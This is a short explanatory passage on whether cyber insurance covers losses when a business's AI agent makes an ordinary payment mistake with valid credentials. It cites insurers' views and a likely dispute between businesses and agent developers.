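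A cyber policy may not pay when an agent makes an ordinary mistake. Insurers usually write these policies for losses caused by an intruder, but an agent that sends $50,000 to the wrong supplier has used its employer's own valid login. According to Cyber Daily, Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters that these are the harder cases. Armilla sells an alternative to such cover, so it benefits if businesses worry about this, but the policies' wording does create the problem.

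Even a business with several policies may have to argue about which one applies. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the likely dispute, in which the business blames the agent's developer and the developer replies that the business set the agent up wrongly. To avoid this, a business should ask its insurer before letting an agent pay anyone whether the policy covers a payment the agent made with a valid login and without any attack.
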